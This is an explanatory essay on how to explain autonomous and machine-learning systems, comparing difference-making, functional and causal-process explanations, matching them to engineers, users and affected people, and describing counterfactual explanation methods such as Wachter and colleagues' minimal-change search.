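# Choosing how to explain an autonomous system: difference-making, functional and causal-process explanation

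## Three ways to explain what an autonomous system did

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects actions or decisions without a person choosing each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones and care robots, as well as many programs, such as chatbots, face recognition software and software that recommends whether a bank should grant a loan. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition, describing a draft standard for any system that can make decisions itself in response to data or some other stimulus, with more or less human intervention.

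When an autonomous system does something surprising or harmful, someone usually asks why. Researchers have studied how to answer since the early days of artificial intelligence, and their field is now called explainable AI. It draws on cognitive science and the philosophy of science, where philosophers have debated the nature of explanation since the 1940s. Answers commonly describe what would have changed the system's behaviour (difference-making explanation), what the system is for (functional explanation), or which internal steps led to the behaviour (causal-process explanation).

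The field has no agreed vocabulary. In the draft standard, "explainability" is the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses "explainability" for a representation of the system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for what an output means in light of the system's designed purpose. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats interpretability and explainability as one property, roughly how well a person could understand a decision in its context, and reserves "explanation" for the act of explaining a decision to someone. A supplier who promises an "explainable" system without defining the word has therefore promised nothing definite. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility”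 for Different Folks*, avoid the problem by using "intelligibility" for whatever people can know or infer about a system, whether others would call the system explainable, interpretable or understandable.

How hard a system is to explain depends heavily on how it was built. Early expert systems ran on rules that a person had written. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, give the example of MYCIN, a program that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and included a question answerer so that they could examine its advice and the reasoning behind it. Many of today's systems are instead learned models, which don't run on rules written by a person. An automatic training procedure adjusts their parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, to fit a large body of data.

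Large language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next, are the best-known case. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers understand the hardware, know the series of matrix multiplications that turns input text into output text, and chose the training objective, but still fail to predict many of the capabilities that emerge.

### One question, three answers

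The draft standard includes a scale for how transparent a robot is to its ordinary users. A robot reaches level 3 if it has a "why did you just do that?" function and level 4 if it has a "what would you do if …?" function. Winfield and colleagues judged in 2021 that both functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. The IEEE, the engineering association that published the final standard, adopted the general principle that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did, but this principle doesn't specify what an explanation should contain.

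A difference-making explanation is a statement of which changes to the inputs would have led the system to do something else. This makes it a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The change has to be an intervention, meaning that one factor changes while the other causes of the outcome stay as they are. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this idea. People can often find a difference-making explanation with only query access, which means they can feed the system inputs and see its outputs but cannot see inside it.

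This kind of explanation leaves the inner workings hidden. Zhou and Danks give the example of a system that takes two numbers, x and y, and returns x² − y². One program might square both numbers and subtract, so that 5 and 3 give 25 − 9 = 16. Another might multiply the sum of the numbers by their difference, 8 × 2 = 16. Both programs give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so nobody could tell from the answers which one the system uses. Yet a person who knows the formula can work out how any change to x or y would affect the result.

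A functional explanation answers the question "What is the system for?" It covers the system's purpose and the conditions under which the system fulfils it. The obvious source is the specification, the developers' written statement of what the system should do and where it may be used. For face recognition software, a functional explanation would include what information a match provides and the conditions in which the software performs acceptably. What NIST calls "interpretability" is close to this. A functional explanation also gives a reason for wanting a system that behaves as it does, whereas a difference-making explanation can stop at the fact that certain inputs lead to certain outputs. But a functional explanation is only as good as the developers' record of what they intended and tested, and philosophers disagree about what gives a thing a function.

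A causal-process explanation describes how an outcome came about by tracing the internal steps the system took to produce it. The approach comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. For a program, the trace may need to include the overall architecture, the parameter values and the program's successive internal states. In 2020, Zhou and Danks thought that deep networks, which are learned models with many layers of artificial neurons, were almost never intelligible in this way. In 2026, Keller and Eisenmann could point to neurons that respond to specific concepts and to circuits inside language models that support multi-step reasoning, but they still considered the methods far from able to account for everything such a model does.

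All three explanations can be true of the same event. As Zhou and Danks argue, which one to give depends on what the person asking wants to do with it.

### Why a derivation may not explain

The leading account of explanation in the mid-twentieth century was simpler. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts, Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by logically deriving a description of it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the derivation cannot do without. For example, an astronomer can derive the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. Hempel thought an explanation gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

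A flagpole and its shadow pose a problem for this account. Light travels in straight lines, so when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h ÷ tan θ. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long, and this derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But the equation can be rearranged as h = s × tan θ, so one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This second derivation uses the same law, true premises and sound logic, yet hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the pole's height.

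Salmon added a case whose premises include an irrelevant fact. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore Jones fails to become pregnant. Jones would not have become pregnant even if he had thrown the pills away.

Salmon argued that explanations cite causes, and that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Many philosophers agreed, though Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher kept the idea of derivation and looked for a further condition to add to it. Bas van Fraassen resisted Salmon's diagnosis with a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length. Here the length of the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, led to the choice of height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy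 also offers a second reading, in which the story contains a functional explanation because the tower has that height for the sake of the shadow. Both replies seem right, and they show how easily "because" can refer to a purpose as well as a cause.

For learned models, the problem with derivation is practical. Anyone with a copy of a language model can derive the exact probability it assigns to each possible next word by carrying out the multiplications, but this doesn't help someone who asked why. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and found two habits that help explain this. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they rarely if ever expect the complete cause. They select one or two causes from a very large number, and those causes are not singled out in a list of several billion multiplications.

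The flagpole case also shows that explaining a program's output is different from explaining the fact it reports. Suppose a surveyor has a program that calculates the heights of poles from their shadows. The length of a pole's shadow explains why the program printed "10 metres", because it was the program's input, but it does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Zhou and Danks make the same distinction for medicine. A different symptom can lead a diagnosis program to a different diagnosis, but treating that symptom would not cure the disease. Someone who mistakes an explanation of the program's output for an explanation of the illness will draw the wrong conclusion about what to treat.

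### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists met a similar problem when they tried to explain vision. David Marr began by modelling the brain's circuits, but came to think that even a complete record of what single nerve cells do would leave out what that activity is for. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), he argued that completely understanding an information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out. His example is a supermarket cash register.

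The problem is addition, and a description at this level has to include why the register adds rather than multiplies. It adds because shoppers expect totals to follow certain rules, which Marr observes are the ones that define addition. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing. They expect the total to stay the same whatever order the goods reach the cashier in, and whether they pay for everything together or split the goods into two piles and pay for each separately. If they return an item for a refund, they expect to have spent nothing on it.

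The register also needs a way of representing numbers and a method for combining them. It might use Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Another register could use binary numbers and reach the same totals. The same procedure can also be carried out by different physical means, such as a child with a pencil or the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that two builders made out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It ran a standard procedure that cannot lose.

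Because each level leaves so much choice at the others, Marr thought that some phenomena need an explanation at only one or two of them. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the eye's physical mechanism. When a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, part of the explanation must be a brain circuit with two stable states, but few people would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the drawing's two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

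Marr's levels correspond only loosely to the three kinds of explanation. Zhou and Danks connect causal-process explanation with both the procedure and the physical realisation, and they put functional explanation close to the level of the problem. Difference-making explanation also resembles the level of the problem, since it leaves out how the machine works, but it lacks the argument Marr wanted at that level for why the computation is the right one for the task.

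Learned models make the level of the problem harder to pin down. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as the best place to start, because people define the training objective explicitly and can reason from it to the system's less familiar behaviour. Keller and Eisenmann are warier, because so many capabilities have emerged that nobody predicted from the objective. Separating the objective from the purpose resolves some of the disagreement. Training rewarded the model for predicting the next word, but a company may have installed it to answer customers' questions, and a functional explanation has to cover that job.

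### A delivery robot and a bin

A hypothetical delivery robot travels along a pavement at 2 m/s. Under its specification, it should stop for any object taller than 0.8 m that it would reach in under 3 seconds. A bin comes into view 5 m ahead. The robot would reach it in 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 seconds, which is within the time limit, but the bin is 0.7 m tall, 10 cm below the height threshold.

The robot's height sensor is tilted by about 4.6 degrees, and the software does not correct for the tilt. The tangent of 4.6 degrees is about 0.08, so the sensor overestimates height by 8 cm for every metre of distance. At 5 m the error is 40 cm, so the robot measures the 0.7 m bin as 1.1 m tall and stops.

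## Deciding who needs an explanation and what for

Several people could be puzzled that the robot stopped in front of the bin, and they would need different explanations. The householder who put the bin out wants the robot to get past next week, and needs only a difference-making explanation, namely that the robot would have kept going if the bin had been out of its path. The delivery company's dispatcher must decide whether to keep sending robots down that street. A functional explanation would help the dispatcher by showing that the stop was a fault, since the bin was too low to stop for under the specification. The technician who has to repair the robot needs a causal-process explanation that traces the stop to the sensor's 4.6-degree tilt, a detail that would not help the householder.

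Zhou and Danks build a general argument on differences like these. They begin with a reason some people give for not bothering with explanations.

### Does an intelligible system have to be less accurate?

Let M be all the models a developer could use for a task, and let I be the models in M that people can understand. Every model in I is also in M, so:

best accuracy in I ≤ best accuracy in M

The set of intelligible models, I, is usually much smaller than the set of all candidate models, M, so the most accurate model is probably not in I. If so, a developer who insists on an intelligible model will lose some accuracy. Decision trees, for example, sort cases through a series of simple tests, which makes them easy to follow, but they can predict less well than deep networks. Since developers are under constant pressure to improve accuracy, intelligibility is, according to this argument, desirable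 but not essential.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't determine the size of the gap, which can be zero. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites several empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between measures of explainability and accuracy. Zhou and Danks object instead that the argument treats intelligibility as a property of the model alone, as if I had the same boundary for everyone. In their view, intelligibility also depends on a person's goals and knowledge. A deep network can be unintelligible to an engineer who needs to trace its internal steps, yet intelligible to someone who only needs to know which inputs matter.

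They also reject the assumption that accuracy is the only goal. They argue that accuracy and intelligibility are valuable only as means to people's goals. Someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to ask for an explanation, and may even find that intelligibility gets in the way. Other people have goals that accuracy doesn't serve. For example, a person whom a face recognition system has just misidentified wants to know whether the cause was the lighting or a new haircut, and the system's 99% accuracy doesn't help them find out.

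### Three groups with different goals

Zhou and Danks divide people into engineers, users and affected people. Engineers want to design, develop or deploy the system. Users work with it directly to achieve their own goals, often as part of their job. Affected people don't interact with it directly, but its output helps or hinders their plans. If enough cameras feed a face recognition system, the affected people may include the whole public.

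Each group needs an explanation suited to what its members can do. A person the system identifies controls, at most, some of its inputs, so she needs a difference-making explanation of which aspects of her appearance, the surroundings and the state of the camera led to the match. The person who runs photographs through the system needs a functional explanation, because he can't alter the software but can choose when to rely on it. Engineers can change the system itself, so they need a causal-process explanation, which here includes the learning algorithm, the training data and any later adjustments.

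Companies often keep the fine details of how their systems work secret, but Zhou and Danks point out that only engineers need those details. Protecting trade secrets is therefore not a good reason for a supplier to explain nothing to users or affected people.

The groups are based on goals rather than job titles, so anyone who wants to understand the system's inner workings counts as an engineer. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, also warn against relying on titles, because developers, theorists and data scientists may all want the same thing from an explanation.

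### What to ask before explaining

Someone preparing an explanation can start by asking what the person receiving it can change. Suppose a face recognition gate at an airport refuses a traveller. The traveller can take off a hat or stand closer, but can't replace the camera. Information about the camera can still be useful, though. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an insurer that rejects a request because of an existing medical condition. The patient can't change the condition, but knowing about it lets her look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. The question should therefore cover what a person can change outside the system as well as the inputs they can change.

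The next step is to establish what the person must decide, and when. A border officer deciding whether to let a traveller through needs an explanation of one refusal while the traveller is standing there. A manager who is thinking of buying twenty gates needs to know beforehand how they behave in general. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations in this way, by whether they concern one output or the whole model and by whether people need them before, during or after the event.

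The right explanation also depends on what the person already knows. Dhar and colleagues rate typical audiences on their knowledge of the field and of the technology. Doctors and bankers know their field well but know little about the technology, while developers know the technology well but little about the field. Auditors know a moderate amount about both, and patients and customers usually know little about either. These ratings are only starting points, since a patient may also be a cardiologist.

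The same explanation can be more useful to people who know more. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, report on a workshop where 33 practitioners, lawyers, policymakers and researchers discussed such cases, including a program that screens applications to rent flats. Participants expected that brokers and well-informed applicants would use its explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would go on being rejected. Although they did not measure this effect, their prediction is a reason to ask what an applicant would do with an explanation. One participant suggested using simpler models whose explanations people could act on.

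The kind of explanation a person needs can change as their role changes. In an example from Zhou and Danks, a member of the public affected by face recognition takes a job at a government agency that uses it, and later starts adapting the software. At first, she needs to know what led the system to identify her. In her new job, she needs to know when she can rely on a match, and once she starts modifying the system, she needs to know how it works inside.

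People can also have several goals at once. Zhou and Danks doubt that this causes much trouble, because going from affected person to user to engineer mostly means adding information. They also conjecture, without offering data, that people tend to switch quickly between goals instead of holding them all at the same time.

### Six roles in a bank

Tomsett and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, had already proposed a finer division based on people's roles. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, illustrates their six roles with a system that estimates loan risk, and matches each role to questions drawn from Marr's levels. In Zednik's usage, "what" questions are about which outputs go with which inputs. "Why" questions are about what those inputs and outputs stand for in the world, and whether the system follows a real pattern there. "How" questions are about the steps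 between input and output, and "where" questions are about which physical components carry out those steps.

| Role | Who this is at the bank | Zednik's main question | Closest of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters an applicant's details | What | Users |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan | Why | Users |
| Decision-subject | Loan applicant | Why | Affected people |
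| Data-subject | Earlier applicant whose records trained the system | Why | Affected people |
| Creator | Software engineer or system administrator | How and where | Engineers |
| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why | No clear match |

The finer division is useful when applied to users. The teller must know that the system expects a date of birth with the year first, while the back-office employee must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. Neither would gain much from the other's information, and Zhou and Danks accept that their group of users might need to be split this way.

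Data-subjects fit the three groups less well. An earlier applicant whose records helped train the system isn't waiting for a decision, so explaining what would have changed a decision wouldn't help her. She may want to know which of her data the bank holds, or in which country it processes them. Zednik counts the question about country as a "where" question, although such questions mostly concern creators.

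Zednik's "why" also requires more than a difference-making explanation. In a well-known story, probably apocryphal, a neural network is trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. All the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, so the network learns to recognise the weather. "A clear sky would have changed the answer" is a correct difference-making explanation. But an officer deciding whether to fire also needs to know that the network isn't responding to tanks at all, and to see this, has to compare what the network responds to with what it is for.

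### Investigators, assessors and courts

McDermid and colleagues list accident investigators, regulators, courts and insurers among the people who may need an explanation. These groups have a strong claim to one even though they don't build or use the system and it doesn't affect their own plans.

An accident investigator has to find out what happened and recommend how to prevent it happening again. She needs to know the system's inner workings, which would make her an engineer in Zhou and Danks's sense. But she also needs to know whether the operator used the system within its specification and whether a different input would have prevented the accident. Because she needs all three kinds of explanation for a single report, she is a difficult case for the conjecture that people rarely have several groups' goals at once. Zednik adds that after a fatal crash, someone may have to locate the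 component that processed the last moments of data, even if the system no longer runs.

Safety assessors usually have to decide whether to approve a system before anything has gone wrong. McDermid and colleagues compare two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy was 86.5% and 87.1%, which gives an assessor little reason to prefer either. The researchers then estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions. In the slightly more accurate network, age and gender mattered noticeably. In the other, age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance, and details that clinicians normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, mattered more. The researchers caution that ignoring someone's gender doesn't make a network fair. Still, an assessor who sees the comparison knows to ask the manufacturer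 about differences that the accuracy figures don't show.

A court deciding who is liable has to look beyond the system to the people behind it. The developers of a driverless car, for instance, choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer pedestrians. McDermid and colleagues argue that technical methods can show that an input weighed heavily in a decision but can't justify giving it that weight. The people who made the choices have to provide that justification. None of the three kinds of explanation includes it, although Zhou and Danks say that others could extend their list.

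### When affected people want reasons

Affected people can need this kind of justification too. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines that a hiring program rejects Nora, a competent job applicant, because she is a woman. This explanation may be true and Nora may understand it, but it doesn't justify the rejection, because the program should not have used her gender. Kasirzadeh objects on these grounds that Zednik's approach of matching roles to techniques covers what people need to know but leaves out the values by which they judge the explanation. It also leaves out ethicists, policymakers and social scientists, who have their own reasons to assess the explanation.

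Zhou and Danks could reply that a difference-making explanation was enough here, since it exposed the bias and gave Nora grounds for complaint. In a harder case from Taylor, a lender refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. The lender may use loan history because it shows whether someone borrows responsibly, or merely because it correlates with wealth. Either way, a longer history would have changed the decision, so the applicant can't tell whether the lender treated her fairly without asking why loan history counts.

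The same difficulty arises when someone wants to contest a decision. Buijsman notes that a decision can be mistaken because of faulty data, missing information or bad reasoning. A loan applicant who knows which data the lender used can spot a wrong address or a missing payslip, but she needs to know the lender's reasoning to challenge it.

Several philosophers argue that people have a right to explanation, whatever the law currently gives them. In Buijsman's summary, Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on informed self-advocacy, meaning that people should be able to present their interests, plan their actions under the rules and get mistakes corrected. Seth Lazar appeals to democratic legitimacy, because automated systems give some people power over others, and that power needs proper authority even when it produces good results.

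Taylor is sympathetic to these aims but doubts that they establish a right, because a right has to be important enough to justify the burden of providing it. For complex systems, it isn't clear that anyone can reliably supply even difference-making explanations, though Zhou and Danks are more optimistic because query access is often enough. Taylor also thinks it may make no sense to ask a program for its reasons, just as it makes no sense to ask a cloud why it rained. If people ask the company instead, then banks, hospitals and social media firms would have to reveal far more than anyone demanded of a bank manager. Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. For example, people can object to a lender's system that consistently favours the rich without an explanation of its decisions.

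The point about clouds is the least convincing of these. A lender chose to let its system use loan history, and its staff may or may not be able to defend that choice. Taylor accepts that a program may reflect its owner's reasons but replies that companies often keep these secret. Companies can change that policy, however. Outcomes are also a limited substitute for explanations. Statistics about thousands of loans may reveal a pattern of discrimination, but they won't help one applicant challenge the reasoning in her own case. Taylor concedes that it's unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

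These objections count more against how Zhou and Danks assign explanations than against the principle behind it. Contesting a decision is also a goal, so their approach implies that people who want to contest a decision should get the information they need to do so. The procedure also needs to ask affected people whether they want a different result next time or think this result was wrong.

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, rejects the principle itself, arguing that explanations have value in themselves, as well as for what they achieve, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. The disagreement matters most for someone like a patient who has received the right treatment, can't change anything and has no complaint. Zhou and Danks's view gives her a claim to an explanation only if it would serve some interest of hers, while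 Colaner's allows that she may have one anyway. Zhou and Danks could count being treated as a person among her interests, but then almost everyone would have a reason to ask for almost any explanation, and the three groups would be less useful for deciding what to provide.

### Can proven accuracy be enough?

The philosopher Alex London defended the opposite view for medicine in 2019, that even in high-stakes decisions people can do without explanations if a system has proved accurate enough. As both Taylor and Buijsman recount, London argues that medicine already often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical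 trials showed they were wrong.

On this view, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand can harm patients. If 1,000 patients have a disease, a system that detects 95% of cases misses 50 of them, and one that detects 90% misses 100. A hospital that chooses the second system for its clarity has to justify 50 extra missed diagnoses.

Durán and Jongsma, as Buijsman describes their position, also defend opaque systems but require more than good test results. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail their standard even if it did well in tests, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, again without understanding the model.

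In reply, Buijsman grants that outcomes matter. But in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and an accurate system improves that decision only if the person knows when to follow the system and when to overrule it. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and were right 55.5% of the time without help. Participants who could also see the answers of a system that was 86% accurate would have done far better by copying it, but they were right only 53.9% of the time because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it.

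People can also trust a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less time and effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

These results are good evidence that a system's accuracy doesn't determine how good the decisions will be, but weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation, such as scores for the importance of each input, have made little or no difference in experiments. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check have done better, but only in a few studies. Buijsman also concedes that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it still leads to better decisions. In that case, the remaining argument for explanations is that people should get reasons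 for decisions and a chance to contest them.

Buijsman proposes making sure that someone can explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the system. One program for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests but doesn't recommend a diagnosis. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis by pointing to the test results. At a health insurance company, a program pays claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI. If the employee refuses a claim, the claimant can ask them why. Claimants who are paid only after this second check might still want to know why the program didn't pay them straight away, and the employee may be unable to tell them.

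## Explaining by what would have changed the outcome

The insurance claimant who had to wait for an employee to check her claim can't get reasons from the program, but someone who can rerun it could find out what would have changed the result. Perhaps the program would have paid her at once if she had attached a receipt. That would be a difference-making explanation, and James Woodward worked out when such a statement explains anything.

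### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives a simple version of Woodward's theory. X explains Y if changing X, while holding the other causes of Y fixed, is accompanied by a change in Y or its probability. Suppose a company rejects a job applicant. Her references explain the rejection if better ones would have got her the job with the rest of her application unchanged, but not if the company would have rejected her anyway, however poor her references were.

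The condition about other causes guards against a common mistake. Applicants with good references often have more experience too, so comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants can't show which of the two affected the outcome. We can test whether the references did by swapping them in a single application and leaving everything else the same.

This also resolves the flagpole and birth control pill cases. Shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole's height, and taking away John Jones's pills doesn't change whether he becomes pregnant.

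Woodward requires a full explanation to include a general rule, at least roughly true, that connects values of X with values of Y. The rule must give the actual outcome and correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value of X. Suppose a bank lends up to four times a person's income. This rule explains why the bank refused £150,000 to someone earning £30,000, whose limit was £120,000, and it shows that an income of £37,500 would have been enough.

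The best description of a cause depends on which alternatives are possible, so an explainer has to know what those are. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, retells Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red patches. Sophie sees a scarlet patch and pecks. "Because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. "Because it was red" is better than either. But in a laboratory that has only scarlet and transparent patches, none of these answers would mislead anyone.

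### Applying the theory to learned models

Learned models suit this theory better than most things people want to explain, because anyone with query access can change one input, keep the others fixed and look at the new output. By contrast, nobody can rerun last year's economy with a different interest rate.

*Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* examines two attempts to use Woodward's theory in this way, one by Watson and Floridi and one by Buijsman. Watson and Floridi describe an "explanation game" between Alice, who wants to understand an output, and Bob, who can query the model as often as he likes. Alice first states the outcome she had expected instead, the terms in which she wants an answer and the decision she has to make. Bob then builds a simpler model that imitates the original for cases like hers. She asks him about hypothetical cases until she can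 predict the answers herself.

Watson and Floridi score the resulting explanation on how closely Bob's model matches the original, how well Alice can predict Bob's model, and how much the answer helps with her decision. An explanation that does best on one score often does worse on another. The players therefore look for explanations that they can't improve on one score without lowering another, and Alice chooses among these.

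Buijsman puts more weight on the general rule. A single counterfactual such as "with a higher income you would have got the loan" seems to explain the refusal because the listener fills in a rule about income and lending. That rule may be wrong, since learned models can respond to their inputs in very irregular ways. Buijsman therefore wants an explanation to include a rule that covers both the actual case and a contrasting one. Other things being equal, a rule explains more if it covers more cases or covers them more accurately.

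*Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* raises the objection that both accounts are about how an algorithm generates an output, and fall short when someone asks why. How much this matters depends on what the person wants. Alice might learn to predict every refusal by a lender's system and still not know why the lender counts loan history, which Taylor's mortgage applicant needed to know. If she only wants a different answer next time, predicting the system is enough.

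Buijsman now doubts that the causal form of the theory applies to learned models. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that a learned model is a mathematical object, and that mathematical objects don't cause anything. The computer that runs the model goes through a causal process, but another computer could run the same model. Buijsman still keeps the what-if questions, because a model's output depends on its inputs, parameters and training data.

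A face recognition system's accuracy, for example, depends on its training data. Some systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training data made up mostly of light-skinned faces, and the gap narrowed considerably once developers used more representative data. An explanation that cites the training data helps developers, who can collect more photographs, but a traveller stuck at an airport gate needs one that cites the inputs.

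### What developers have to supply

An explainer must be able to query the version of the system that made the decision. They also need a record of the inputs to that decision, because they can't change one and keep the others fixed without knowing what the others were.

Testing a copy of the software isn't always enough. Buijsman points out that a running system gives the same answers as the abstract model only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. The delivery robot's fault is in its sensor, so if someone typed the bin's true height into the software, the software would let the robot drive on. The tester has to test the whole robot, either by putting real bins in front of it or by using a simulator that reproduces the tilt.

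The number of queries the developers allow also matters. Twenty inputs with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take about three million years, so testers have to choose which to try. If the system's output varies at random, as a chatbot's often does, they must also repeat each query and compare how often each answer comes up.

For each input, developers should state the permitted range and whether it takes only certain values. Otherwise, a search for changes may return a negative age or 2.5 children. They should also state which inputs change together. A woman can't have another pregnancy without also getting older, so changing the number of pregnancies while keeping age fixed may not describe any real person.

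The explainer then needs to know which inputs the person can change, how quickly and how easily. Developers may be able to say that a date of birth is fixed and a savings balance isn't, but only the applicant knows whether she could save another £2,000 by June.

People can use much of this information before any decision is made. Vaassen points out that someone planning a job application has good reason to ask which factors will affect its outcome. Even a reliable and fair system can undermine people's autonomy if it leaves them unable to prepare for decisions that shape their lives. According to Vaassen, a review of more than 100 texts on explainable AI found 28 aims for explanations, but none of them was to help affected people influence the outcome.

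Difference-making explanations require less than an account of the system's inner workings. Zhou and Danks consider them fairly easy to provide, partly because the people who receive them need no technical knowledge. Sometimes people don't even need figures, only to know that more savings would help and a larger loan would hurt.

### Searching for the smallest change

The best-known method for finding such changes automatically comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to understand a decision, have grounds to contest it and know how to get a better one without having to understand the system. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000.

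Let x be the applicant's actual details, f(x) the system's output for them, and y′ the output she wants. The method looks for altered details x′ that make this total as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered details give an output far from the one she wants. The second, d, measures how far the altered details are from her real ones. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The search starts with a value of λ and finds the best x′, then raises λ and tries again until the output is close enough to y′. This gives a small change to her details that produces the result she wanted.

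All of this depends on how d measures distance, since a pound of income and a year of age aren't comparable. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it usually varies, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| ÷ MAD of the input

Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The median is £30,000, and the five incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000. The median of those differences, £10,000, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Raising an income from £30,000 to £45,000 counts as a distance of 1.5, because the £15,000 change is divided by the MAD. The very high income has little effect on the measure. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs, which makes them easier to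 follow.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a prediction well below average. When the researchers measured distance as the sum of unscaled squared differences, the search changed the student's race to −0.3, although the field used 0 for white and 1 for black.

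Restricting race to 0 or 1 led to a different unrealistic result. The search raised this student's grade average to 5.3 and another's to 8.4, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, and the formula didn't adjust for this, so it treated an enormous change in grades as small. With the MAD-based distance, the student's grade average stayed at 3.3, and the answer was an exam score of 33.5 and a change of race to white.

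The paper's title refers to explanation without opening the black box, but this applies mainly to the person who receives the explanation. The search is efficient because it uses the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Someone with only query access must estimate the gradient with many extra queries or use a slower method.

Images are also a problem because the smallest change that flips a classification is often too slight for anyone to see. Attackers use nearly the same search to fool image recognition. The airport gate may well have opened if several hundred pixels had been imperceptibly lighter, but the traveller can do nothing with that information. Wachter and colleagues therefore insisted that an altered input must be possible as well as close to the original. In 2017 they thought counterfactuals would not reliably explain image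 classifications until researchers could better characterise real images.

Later methods have tried to meet this requirement, for example by accepting only altered inputs that resemble the training data. Buijsman also mentions tools by Biswas and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues that use techniques from causal inference. In a seminar presentation, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2024) complained that existing explanation tools often contradict one another and that the field has produced many methods but little theory. They proposed building explanations from necessity and sufficiency. Roughly, a factor is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring the outcome about.

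Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, note that many explanation tools work without access to the model's internals, so their results may reflect correlations in the data or peculiarities of the tool. There is also usually no known right answer to compare the results with. Schuster and Boge recommend checking first that a tool gives consistent explanations for suitably related cases, and then that different tools agree.

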